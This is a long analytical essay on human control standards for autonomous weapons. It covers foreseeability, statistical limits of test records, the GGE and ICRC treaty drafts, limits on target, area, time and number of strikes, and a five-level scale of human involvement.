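One legal assessment before launch could reasonably cover a whole month of strikes if the person making it could foresee them all. Some lawyers and engineers would base a control standard on this idea, so that a person controls a weapon to the extent that they can foresee its effects, however long the delay before the strike. Under that standard, an engineer who sets a ten-hour timer on a charge in a sealed tunnel controls the explosion well, because nothing in the tunnel will change overnight.

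Delay matters under this standard only because it gives the surroundings time to change. A missile that flies for seven minutes into a busy shipping lane may be under less control than a sea mine that spends a week in a naval harbour closed to all other traffic. The standard is stricter than the loose reading because it rules out a weapon that patrols a whole country for a month, since nobody could foresee what it will hit. It is more lenient than the strict reading because nobody has to approve each target.

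### Reliability, understanding and foresight

Calling a weapon predictable may mean that it responds the same way whenever its sensor receives the same input (reliability), that the user understands why it reacts as it does, or that the user can foresee what it will encounter after activation. A weapon can be predictable in one of these senses and unpredictable in another.

| Weapon and setting | Same input, same response? | Does the user understand why it strikes? | Can the user foresee what it will meet? |
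|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine under a public road | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, alone on the open sea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, among friendly ships | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Probably | No | No |
| Drone with trained image software, in a valley that holds only enemy vehicles | Yes | Only partly | Yes |

The mine fails only on foresight. No improvement to its pressure plate would tell the soldier what will drive over it next.

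A ship's crew can learn the few tests of course and speed that the Phalanx applies, and on the open sea almost nothing except a missile will pass them. Near other ships, the crew is less able to predict what the gun will target. The gunners on the *Jarrett* in 1991 probably understood their gun well, but did not expect it to lock on to the *Missouri*'s chaff.

In 2003, Patriot crews lacked both understanding and foresight because they had no good way to know that a returning jet could meet the software's broad criteria for a missile.

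The drone in the valley shows that being able to predict a weapon's effects can sometimes make up for a poor understanding of how it works. Its developers may be unable to say which features of an image make the software react. This does little harm if everything in the valley is a lawful target, but it matters as soon as a farm lorry might drive in.

Users also need less foresight if they can correct a mistake. To do so, an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working link or switch, according to a working paper circulated by the United Nations (2019). Someone who uses a mine has none of these and must foresee everything before arming it.

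### What a clean test record proves

Armed forces usually support claims about a weapon's behaviour with tests. If a weapon has probability *p* of striking the wrong thing in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a wrong strike is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After *n* tests without a failure, testers want to know how large the failure rate *p* could be without making that record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is known as the rule of three.

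| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on wrong strikes | Wrong strikes in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 clean trials, testers can be fairly confident that the weapon errs less than once in 100 uses. They cannot tell a perfect weapon from one that errs once in 1,000, because the imperfect one has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. If one trial goes wrong, they need about 475 trials in total to be as confident that the error rate is below 1%, and if two go wrong, about 630.

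Few armed forces could afford to test so many live weapons. If a missile cost $1.5 million, 300 shots would cost $450 million and 30,000 would cost $45 billion. Engineers therefore mount a missile's seeker under an aircraft and fly it past ships repeatedly without firing, and they run many more trials in simulation. These methods provide many trials cheaply, but a simulation contains only the situations its programmers thought of.

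Very low published failure rates usually depend on calculation as well as testing. The Pentagon's figure for mines that stay active too long is 6 in a million, and supporting it by testing alone would take about 500,000 trials without a failure. Engineers can instead test the timer and the backup battery separately and multiply their failure rates, but this works only if the two fail independently. Severe cold, for instance, might affect both.

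### Trials that resemble one another

The bound holds only for conditions like those of the tests. Suppose a drone makes no errors in 300 trials, all in good weather, but picks the wrong vehicle 20% of the time in fog. If one day in ten is foggy where the army uses it, and it flies as much on a foggy day as on a clear one, its overall error rate is at least 2%, twice the upper bound calculated from the trials.

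Repeated trials in one place can also create false confidence. Suppose a navy fires 30 shots at each of ten sites, and the missile errs only near certain kinds of coastline. All 30 shots at a site then succeed or fail together, so the navy has only ten independent trials. If there are no failures, those ten trials support an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials.

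Delegates in Geneva argued about this when they discussed testing in the final week of the GGE. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Australia asked the chair to put back the word "realistic" before "simulations". Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might establish a weapon's performance.

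A network of sensors and weapons is harder still to test. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari examines paragraph 25 of the GGE's adopted report, which describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together". One sensor might find a target, another might confirm it, and the nearest launcher might fire. Sari points out that it may be impossible to know in advance which combination will make up the weapon. Choosing one each from ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight launchers gives 400 combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would take 120,000 trials.

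### Decoys and trained software

The rule of three assumes that errors are accidents that occur at a steady rate. But an enemy looks for whatever fools the weapon and does it as often as possible. A decoy that fools a missile once in tests may fool it nearly every time in a war, after the enemy has learned how to use it. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but a test without errors shows only that those people did not find a weakness in the time they had.

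Machine learning makes such weaknesses harder to anticipate. A pressure plate reacts to a single quantity, so testers can try a range of weights and be fairly sure of what happens in between. A camera image contains millions of values, and the software can respond differently to two images that look alike to a person. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle that image software classified as a rifle from most angles.

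Paul Scharre recounts a trial that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran with US Marines. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day the Marines tried to reach the robot unseen. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind branches stripped from a fir tree. The system detected none of them. It had learned what walking people look like, so its success over the first six days was little evidence that it would detect people who did something else.

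Failing to detect a Marine under a box makes a weapon less effective for its owner, but mistaking a toy for a rifle may kill a child. Defenders of control standards care mainly about the second kind of error, so a test report that combines both in one accuracy figure is of little use to them.

Trained software also changes more often than a fuze does. If developers retrain it on new images, the earlier trials are evidence only about the old version. They may still give some reassurance when the change is small, but developers cannot always tell from the training data how much the weapon's behaviour has changed. A weapon that kept learning after launch would be worse, since no tests could cover what it might learn.

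### The ban on unpredictable weapons

In its position paper, the ICRC (2026) urges states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained", before such weapons spread. It cites as precedents the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, both adopted before armed forces had widely used the weapons.

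Those bans applied to objects that an inspector could recognise anywhere. An inspector could not tell by examining a missile whether its effects are predictable, because that depends partly on where a navy fires it. The ICRC's proposal would therefore in effect ban only the types of weapon that are too erratic or opaque to be predictable in any setting. It would limit how armed forces use all others.

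The word "or" in the proposal also allows two readings. Read literally, the proposal bans a weapon only if people can neither understand, predict nor explain it. The ICRC presumably means to ban any weapon that people cannot understand, cannot predict or cannot explain. The readings differ for software that has an excellent test record but makes decisions nobody can explain, and for the mine under the public road, which everyone understands but whose victims nobody can predict.

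The GGE's drafts contained a prohibition with a similar purpose. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper describes paragraph 32 of the July draft as forbidding the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The GGE's wording adds an express requirement to anticipate the effects.

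This prohibition probably survived into the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to United Nations transcripts, Peru praised the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 33 of the 3 September draft, and the following day, hours before adoption, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those that use the word "must". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final report restricts systems that cannot comply with international law.

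A second provision, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, was more specific but fared worse. It required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. "Traceable" means that investigators can reconstruct how the software reached a result, including which data it learned from. Ukraine's delegate called requiring predictability and reliability common sense, since any responsible commander would want both. The United Arab Emirates asked what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. Singapore, France and Australia wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", while Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

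On 3 September the chair conceded that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms of IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he also weakened the underlying duty, from requiring states to ensure that people understood the weapon to requiring only that people could understand it. Chile complained the same day that explainability no longer had the same weight as the other three qualities. All four were gone by the time the text was adopted, according to Human Rights Watch, which names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording.

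In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of the preparatory meeting, the chair described what remained after the deletions. He said the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand an autonomous weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This keeps much of the purpose of the deleted terms. But his summary does not specify who must be able to understand the weapon, and a manufacturer's engineers may understand it when the sailor who switches it on does not.

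In the final week, the text also lost most of what it had said about weapons not yet in use. The chair deleted a paragraph that, as Chile described it, prohibited states from manufacturing autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and Human Rights Watch reports that references to design and development were also removed. A state could therefore build a weapon with unforeseeable effects without violating the prohibition, as long as it did not use the weapon. This makes the rule harder to apply, because engineers do most of their testing during development, when faults are also cheapest to fix.

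### Certifying the weapon

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a standard centred on testing. People would still decide which targets to attack, but a weapon could attack them by itself only after rigorous tests had shown that it did so better than people in similar conditions.

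Her argument begins with human error. Tired or frightened people misidentify targets, as several of the air defence cases show, so keeping a person in the decision can get people killed. The statistics support her wish to keep autonomous weapons away from moving, unidentified objects for now. This is because testers can try a weapon against one type of building under most of the conditions it will meet, but not against everything that might drive down a road.

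Comparing weapons with people gives certifiers a benchmark that the diplomats lack. If people attack the wrong thing once in 100 attempts at a given task, about 300 trials without an error would show that a weapon does better. If they err once in 1,000 attempts, it would take about 3,000. Nobody knows these human error rates well, because armed forces investigate mistaken shootings but seldom publish how many were correct, and people may behave differently in a test than under fire.

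Certification also covers only part of what can go wrong. In May 1999, American satellite-guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the planners had the wrong location for their intended target, a Yugoslav supply agency. The bombs flew to the coordinates they were given and would probably have passed any test of accuracy. Cummings would leave the choice of target to people, but certifying a weapon might make them less inclined to check the information they give it.

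Another problem is that the armed force that wants the weapon usually runs the tests. Civil aviation deals with this conflict of interest by giving a regulator the power to ground an airliner. Few governments would let an outside body withdraw a weapon from service or see the test results. A certificate would therefore reassure the weapon's users more than their enemies or civilians in the area.

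### Can a predictable weapon be acceptable?

A machine gun that shoots everyone who enters a residential street has highly predictable effects. It works the same way each time, and its owner understands it and knows that most of the people who enter will be residents. A standard that required only foresight would permit it, even though foresight shows that the owner is in control of the killing without making the killing lawful. The GGE's wording avoids this result by requiring users to limit the effects as well as anticipate them, so an owner who foresees the deaths of residents has all the more reason not to switch the gun on.

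The ICRC proposes a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it repeated the call in December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). In its August paper, it says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful harm, including harm to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. This argument is partly about prediction, since when a weapon is activated, nobody can foresee who will surrender. The objection in the December title goes further, because people who think a machine should never decide whether a person dies will still object if the machine is predictable.

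The lack of an agreed threshold is a more practical problem. "Sufficiently predictable" could mean one wrong strike in 100 or one in 10,000, and a single figure would suit few weapons. An error rate of 1% means one expected mistake for an army that fires 100 missiles in a war, but 1,000 for an army that launches 100,000 drones. It also matters whether a typical mistake hits an empty field or a hospital.

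States have agreed on numerical limits before, in Amended Protocol II, for scattered mines that outlast their timers. Engineers can test a mine's timer and battery on a range, but the rate at which a mine or missile hits the wrong thing depends on who else is nearby, so a treaty could set a limit on that rate only for a defined setting. Without such a limit, each commander will decide what is sufficient, as commanders already do when they judge proportionality.

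Critics can also complain of a double standard, because armed forces tested many old weapons far less than anyone now proposes to test new ones. Before the Second World War, the US Navy developed a torpedo exploder that reacted to a ship's magnetic field. In live trials in 1926, the Navy fired two torpedoes with the exploder at a hull, and one failed to explode. That result is statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to 97%. American submarines went to war with the exploder anyway, and crews reported for well over a year that torpedoes were exploding too early or not at all.

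Some of the difference in treatment is fair. Old sensors usually react to one or two physical quantities, so they need fewer trials than a camera with trained software. Decades of service can also count as evidence if records were kept. If navies could document 3,000 independent patrols with the Phalanx in automatic mode and no wrong engagement, the rule of three would put the error rate below about one patrol in 1,000 for similar waters. The count would have to include patrols like the *Jarrett*'s, which did involve a wrong engagement.

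The same opportunity to test would do little to make the effects of the mine under the public road predictable. An army could set off 30,000 of its mines on a test range without a single failure and still not know who will drive over the one under the road.

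## Limiting targets, area, time and number of strikes

Bounded use limits a weapon's target types, area, duration, number of strikes and setting. This reduces what can happen after activation, ideally until one person can judge all of it beforehand. For example, an army that wanted to know who would drive over its mine could close the road to civilians, post guards at both ends and remove the mine after an hour. The mine would work as before, but the soldier who armed it would have much less to foresee.

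### What each limit contributes

A limit on target types restricts the target profile a user may choose. If the hypothetical drone that searches for army trucks over a town were limited to tanks, its user would no longer have to worry about a baker who delivers bread in an old army truck. The software may still mistake something else for a tank, because the limit doesn't make the drone better at recognizing tanks.

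A limit on duration keeps the user's information current. Someone who has studied live pictures of the town at noon knows fairly well what will be in its streets ten minutes later, but very little about what will be there a week later. This matters more for autonomous weapons than for others, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for SIPRI. Because the surroundings help to trigger the strike, people can decide to use force much further in advance, based on assumptions about what the situation will be when the strike happens.

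A limit on area reduces how much the user has to know. One square kilometre of the town may contain one school, while the whole district may contain twenty.

A limit on the number of strikes stops a weapon from repeating a mistake, though it doesn't prevent the first one. If faulty software mistakes delivery vans for army trucks, one drone destroys one van, while fifty drones with the same software could destroy fifty before anyone noticed. After the last permitted strike, somebody has to activate the weapon again, and can first look at what it hit.

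Keeping civilians out of the area probably does the most to protect them, because most other errors then only destroy military equipment or waste ammunition. An army can use fences and guards, or choose a place where nobody lives. It also has to keep checking for civilians, who may enter a closed area. The *Jagvivek*, for example, was in waters that the US Navy said it had closed.

The power to intervene lets the user respond to something they failed to foresee. It works well when there is time to act, as with a munition that is still circling when a ceasefire begins, but badly with a gun that fires within two seconds. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link. If the drone has to break off when it loses the link, jamming stops the attack, but if it carries on, the user can no longer stop it.

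### From SIPRI's questions to the GGE's list

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac examined what IHL requires of people who use autonomous weapons. They concluded that lawful use depends on people being able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably, limit them as the law demands, and trace them back to whoever was responsible. They found no general answer in the law to how much human involvement this takes, and they did not propose any particular limits. They asked governments, among other things, "how far back in time and how far in space" a person may make the judgements that IHL requires.

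The SIPRI report traces much of the disagreement to two views of IHL. On one view, the law regulates only effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as it expects no unlawful harm. Limits on time and area are then a way to avoid harm, and good enough software could replace them. On the other view, the law also requires people to make certain judgements. Limits would remain necessary even with perfect software, because they keep a person's judgement close to the strike it is meant to cover.

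The ICRC's position paper proposes a treaty that would limit the types of target and the duration, geographic scope and scale of each operation. Armed forces could use autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time or, where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself. These rules are meant to keep the possible strikes few enough for a commander to judge in advance.

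Governments accepted some of these limits fairly early. According to Digital Watch, the GGE on LAWS told states in its 2023 report to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. Its draft of 18 December 2025 expanded this into five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control.

One measure in the draft required states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects. Another required that the weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning while in use. Without that rule, the other limits would have little effect, since a drone confined to one valley could extend its own search to the next. The draft also called for a responsible chain of command and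 a defined perimeter.

The draft's measure on deactivation was looser. It called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or disable themselves. A mine with a 30-day timer satisfies the second option, although nobody can deactivate it before the timer runs out.

By July 2026 the list had become four measures in paragraph 36 of the draft final report. Bonnie Docherty described them to the group on 1 September in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). They were oversight by a chain of command; limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements; a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters; and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

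These limits probably survived the final week's cuts, although delegates reworded the paragraph. Türkiye was still citing paragraph 36(d) hours before adoption, and Human Rights Watch, which objected to several deletions, does not list the limits among them. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate preferred the original version but would accept a revision, and argued that human control also helps determine who is responsible for a war crime. The chair later told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements specify how people exercise control, according to the United Nations transcript.

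Docherty had also asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Türkiye and the chair spoke of "control and human judgment" instead. A government could use that wording to argue that some of the control may come from software.

### The restriction to military objectives by nature

Besides the perimeter, the fifth measure in the December draft included an instruction for states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". The IHL term is "military objectives", but the ICRC understands the clause as a restriction to military objectives by nature. It cites a similar provision in the May 2025 draft. The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction.

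In its August working paper, the ICRC objects that this deletion, together with the lack of a ban on weapons that target people, significantly undermines the whole set of elements. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target when a commander activates the weapon but a civilian object again when the weapon strikes it. The ICRC therefore wants to add a paragraph, 36(b) bis, restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

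The restriction prevents targeting errors that arise because an object's status changes while the weapon is active, but it cannot prevent the sensor from mistaking one kind of object for another.

Sari argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that, by the ICRC's own principles, limits are not enough on their own. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack, as far as feasible. It also holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. Information must therefore be collected and assessed after activation, and if the weapon finds its own targets, only the weapon can do this. A Harpy does some of this, because it compares each signal with its library and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

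The restriction was most likely deleted because it would have gone beyond existing law. IHL allows attacks on objects that are military only because of how they are used, and several governments in the GGE, including Russia and the United States, oppose new limits. The ICRC openly wants the restriction so that the text does more than restate IHL.

The restriction would limit armed forces less than it seems to. A person could still choose a particular bridge or a particular bus full of soldiers and send a guided weapon at it, since paragraph 25 does not cover weapons used against a specific target that people have chosen. However, an army could not release a drone to look for pickup trucks as a class on the grounds that insurgents mount machine guns on some of them. This is a real loss to that army, but civilians drive most of the pickups the drone would find.

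Among legacy weapons, a close-in gun in its accepted role of firing at missiles would easily comply with the deleted clause. The same gun in automatic mode against small boats, one of its newer roles, might not, because a fishing boat packed with explosives is military only because of how it is used. An anti-vehicle mine under a public road would clearly fail. The surviving text calls for states to limit "types of targets" without specifying which types, so a government that sets its drones to attack any vehicle could say that it has set a limit.

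### An illustrative comparison

A simple model shows how much the limits can matter. The expected number of wrongful strikes is *r* × *T* × *p*, where *r* is the rate at which non-targets enter the weapon's area, *T* is the time the weapon is active, and *p* is the chance that its sensor accepts a non-target as a target. The table's figures for three kinds of weapon are invented, so only the method and the rough comparisons matter.

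| Weapon and place | Non-targets entering | Chance of accepting one | Active for | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minefield | 1 civilian a week | 10% | 1 year | 5.2 |
| Minefield | 1 civilian a week | 10% | 30 days | 0.4 |
| Close-in gun at sea | 1 friendly or civilian aircraft a day | 0.1% | 1 hour | 0.00004 |
| Close-in gun at sea | 1 friendly or civilian aircraft a day | 0.1% | 90 days | 0.09 |
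| Loitering munition over a town | 20 civilian lorries an hour | 1% | 2 hours | 0.4 |
| Loitering munition over a closed valley | 1 civilian lorry every 10 hours | 1% | 2 hours | 0.002 |

For the minefield, the 10% combines the chance that a person steps on a mine with the chance that the mine explodes. Cutting the minefield's active time from a year to 30 days reduces its expected harm about twelvefold. Leaving the gun on for 90 days when an hour would be enough multiplies its expected harm by 2,160. That is still about five times less than the expected harm from the 30-day minefield, but the gun's good record at sea may be largely due to crews switching it off.

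Each limit changes a different part of the calculation. A shorter duration reduces *T*. A smaller area, or a fence, reduces *r*, which is why moving the loitering munition from the town to the valley cuts the expected harm by a factor of 200. A narrower target profile usually reduces *p*. An operator who would catch nine in ten wrongful strikes cuts the expected harm to a tenth, but nobody could do that with a gun that must fire within three seconds.

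A limit on the number of strikes caps the result. The figure of 0.4 for the town is for a munition that can strike repeatedly, but a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks. If lorries arrive at random, the chance that at least one triggers it within two hours is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

That figure also assumes that no army trucks are in the town. Suppose two an hour come into view, and the munition recognises each with 90% probability. Army trucks would then trigger it 1.8 times an hour on average and civilian lorries 0.2 times, so one strike in ten would hit a civilian lorry. The munition would almost certainly strike something within two hours, so the chance of a wrongful strike is about 10%. That chance is more than three times as high in a town with no army trucks, because the munition keeps searching until it hits a civilian lorry or runs out of time, so good intelligence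 about where the enemy is also protects civilians.

The model does not include the number of people each strike harms. If every wrongful strike by the gun hit a helicopter and killed four people, 90 days in automatic mode would mean 0.36 expected deaths. If every one hit an airliner and killed 150, it would mean 13.5, which could be more than the minefield causes in a year. The model also excludes harm to civilians near a lawful target and any lives the weapon saves, even though a ship and its crew might be lost during an hour without the gun.

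Its constant rates are also unrealistic. A rate of one civilian a week may rise to hundreds a day when people flee a battle or go home after a war. Mistakes also tend to recur. A radar that mistakes the daily supply helicopter for a missile may do so again the next day. An enemy who learns how to fool the sensor can raise *p* on purpose.

### Five levels of human control

The ICRC would apply its limits to every autonomous weapon it would not ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, instead base their if-then rules on a scale of human involvement. They object that most definitions of meaningful human control apply one formula to every weapon, and so are too permissive or too restrictive. Their example of a permissive formula is the Dutch "wider loop", which counts planning before launch as control. They think it gives little help when a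 target appears unexpectedly, and is especially troubling where civilians are present.

The five-level scale, adapted from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, runs from full human choice (L1) to no human choice after activation (L5). The table shows where legacy weapons fall on it.

| Level | Division of work | Legacy weapons and uses | Status in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Harpoon fired at one tracked warship, HARM fired at a known radar | Default |
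| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Patriot in semi-automatic mode, if the crew compares several contacts | Default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Phalanx in manual mode, Spider | Only as an agreed exception |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode | Only as an agreed exception |
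| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human part | Harpy, CAPTOR, other mines, Harpoon sent to find any warship | Never acceptable |

By default, a person must choose the target at L1 or L2, unless states have agreed internationally on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that L3 may be enough for targets that planners already know to exist and have located with reasonable certainty, because people have in effect already made the decision. L3 may also be enough for unplanned targets in a well-structured setting, provided a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there.

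L4 may be acceptable for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases from rockets and shells. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are treated as strong reasons to require more human control, since all three can make a weapon's behaviour less predictable.

They say human control should allow a person to prevent a breach of IHL, allow investigators to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The last purpose explains why they reject L5 even where the expected harm is tiny. A CAPTOR mine in a remote submarine passage might threaten fewer civilians than many L1 air strikes, but nobody decides whether to sink a particular submarine with its crew aboard.

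The exception for defensive weapons is hard to apply when the operator has almost no time to intervene. L4 requires a supervisor who can override the system and abort the attack, but a tank crew with the Trophy system may have half a second to do so. Trophy is formally at L4 because somebody can switch it off, but during an interception it is at L5. The same is true of a Phalanx facing a fast missile detected at close range. If Amoroso and Tamburrini require a veto that the operator has time to use, they rule out these systems in the emergencies for which armed forces bought them. If an off switch is enough, the operator at L4 can have as little control as the "warm body" that Hawley complained about.

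The exception also does not limit what the defensive weapon may fire at. All three examples attack mainly incoming munitions or aircraft. But a sentry gun that shoots people who approach a barracks also defends an occupied site, and it could qualify for L4 if someone watches it, ready to switch it off. An if-then rule could exclude such guns by limiting the permitted targets, as the American directive does by confining its waiver to weapons that select only equipment.

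### What the limits would permit and forbid

A bounded-use requirement should forbid something that armed forces might want, since otherwise it adds nothing. It should also allow the old weapons that are worth keeping. The next table compares the ICRC's limits with Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels on both criteria.

| Weapon and use | ICRC's limits | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, far from any civilians | Pass | Pass |
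| Phalanx in automatic mode, escorting merchant ships | Fail if read strictly | Pass |
| Harpy over empty desert for two hours | Pass if someone can stop it or it disables itself | Fail |
| Anti-vehicle mine in a fenced and guarded field, with a 30-day timer | Arguable | Fail |
| Anti-vehicle mine under a public road | Fail | Fail |
| Drone hunting for army trucks over a town | Fail | Fail |

Both approaches permit the gun at sea and forbid the mine under the road and the drone over the town. The repaired version of the critic's argument was that any standard loose enough to permit the legacy weapons would also permit the future ones that worry people. That is false for the gun and the drone. The mine is a legacy weapon too, but defenders of control standards have good reason to accept a ban on its use under the road.

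The cases in between, such as a destroyer escorting merchant ships, are harder. Civilians are nearby throughout the escort, and a rule requiring their complete absence would forbid automatic mode when they most need its protection. A more workable rule would depend on whether the gun puts civilians at significant risk. The December draft came closer to this by calling for a perimeter "to minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians". But that wording is too permissive, since a commander can draw a perimeter around a town.

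The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the Harpy. It responds only to military radars, so in two hours over an empty desert it is unlikely to harm a civilian, and someone who cares mainly about effects has little reason to forbid it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it because nobody decides on the individual strike. If they are right, at least one weapon that armed forces have used for decades is unacceptable, and the several states that own the Harpy would be unlikely to agree.

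### The missing numbers

None of the GGE's limits contains a number. An army could restrict a drone to one country, one year and a thousand strikes and say that it had limited area, duration and engagements. The GGE also requires that users be able to anticipate the effects, so critics could object on that basis, but each state would judge its own compliance.

A single numerical limit, like the one-hour rule for drifting mines that negotiators adopted in 1907, would work badly. Suppose negotiators accepted one expected wrongful strike in every 1,000 activations. Under the model above, the longest permissible active time would be *T* = 0.001 ÷ (*r* × *p*), which varies widely across the same four settings.

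| Weapon and place | Longest active time |
|---|---|
| Close-in gun at sea | 24 hours |
| Minefield | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Loitering munition over a closed valley | 1 hour |
| Loitering munition over a town | 18 seconds |

A general one-hour limit would be 200 times too long for the munition over the town and would switch the gun off 23 hours too early. A treaty could instead set the acceptable risk and leave each army to work out the time limit. But each army would then use its own estimates of *r* and *p*, and few governments would sign a treaty that specifies how many civilian lorries they may destroy by mistake.

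A short table of time limits for common combinations of weapon, target and setting seems more realistic, such as a day for supervised anti-missile guns on crewed ships and an hour for munitions searching for radars away from towns. These limits would be rough, and some would be too generous, but they would still rule out the month-long patrol.

A limit on the number of strikes would be ambiguous when the weapon is a network. If ten launchers share a network of sensors, a limit of five strikes could mean five in total or five per launcher, which would allow fifty. A rule would have to attach the limit to the commander's decision to activate the network, because otherwise adding launchers would increase the number of strikes allowed.

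Sari would rather leave context-appropriate control undefined than adopt a shallow definition, and expects formulas based on today's division of work between people and machines to become outdated quickly. That is a fair warning about technical details but a less persuasive reason to have no figures at all, since an undefined term lets every government keep its present practice. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the instrument the GGE must now write as having "no clear content".

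### Exceptions that grow

An exception for close-in guns may at first cover only missiles on the open sea and later widen. The Phalanx became able to fire at boats and helicopters, and the United States extended its waiver for defensive weapons to cover uncrewed vessels. The ICRC sees "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions as part of the same broadening. Each step may seem a small change from the last, and armed forces can then cite the new practice as accepted.

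Amoroso and Tamburrini would require international agreement for each exception, so that a state cannot extend one by itself. This would help if states defined each exception by a use, such as firing at incoming missiles from a crewed ship, and not by a named weapon that its maker can upgrade. The requirement would also slow useful changes. A navy facing a new kind of uncrewed explosive boat might have to wait years for permission to defend itself automatically, and would probably do so without it.

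Renewals can extend a time limit less visibly. If a captain may leave the gun in automatic mode for only an hour but renews the permission every hour for 90 days, the expected number of wrongful strikes is still 0.09. Renewal helps only if the captain rechecks what is nearby each time. Suppose the one friendly aircraft a day is a supply helicopter that arrives around noon. Switching to manual mode for that hour would remove most of the risk and leave the ship with automatic protection for the other 23 hours. A useful time limit therefore has to require a new assessment at each renewal and a record of who made it.

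### Checking limits on use

Limits on time, area and target type are hard to verify because they are mostly set in software. An inspector can count the submunitions in a shell, but inspecting a gun does not reveal how long it was in automatic mode on a past date. Navies also have good reason to hide these settings, since an enemy who knew the limits could attack just outside them. A government might therefore comply with a treaty on bounded use while its rival only pretended to.

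Compliance with most of IHL cannot be verified in advance either. No inspector can establish beforehand that an air force will not bomb a hospital, but the rule against doing so still shapes training, orders and legal advice, and investigators can examine the ruins afterwards. Investigators can also check limits on area and time after an attack, by comparing where a munition's wreckage lies with the area its user declared, and the time of the strike with the time of launch. Satellite images can show whether a minefield is fenced.

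The weapon's records would settle many disputes, but its owner holds them. The December draft called for states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents, so each army would investigate itself. The later deletion of "traceable" from the elements removed an express reason to keep good records. Amoroso and Tamburrini would write duties of transparency and verification into the treaty. A modest version might require armed forces to log each activation with its limits, and to show the log to an agreed outside body after a strike on civilians. Governments that refuse to disclose their test results would probably resist this too, but the log would reveal far less than those results about how the weapon works.
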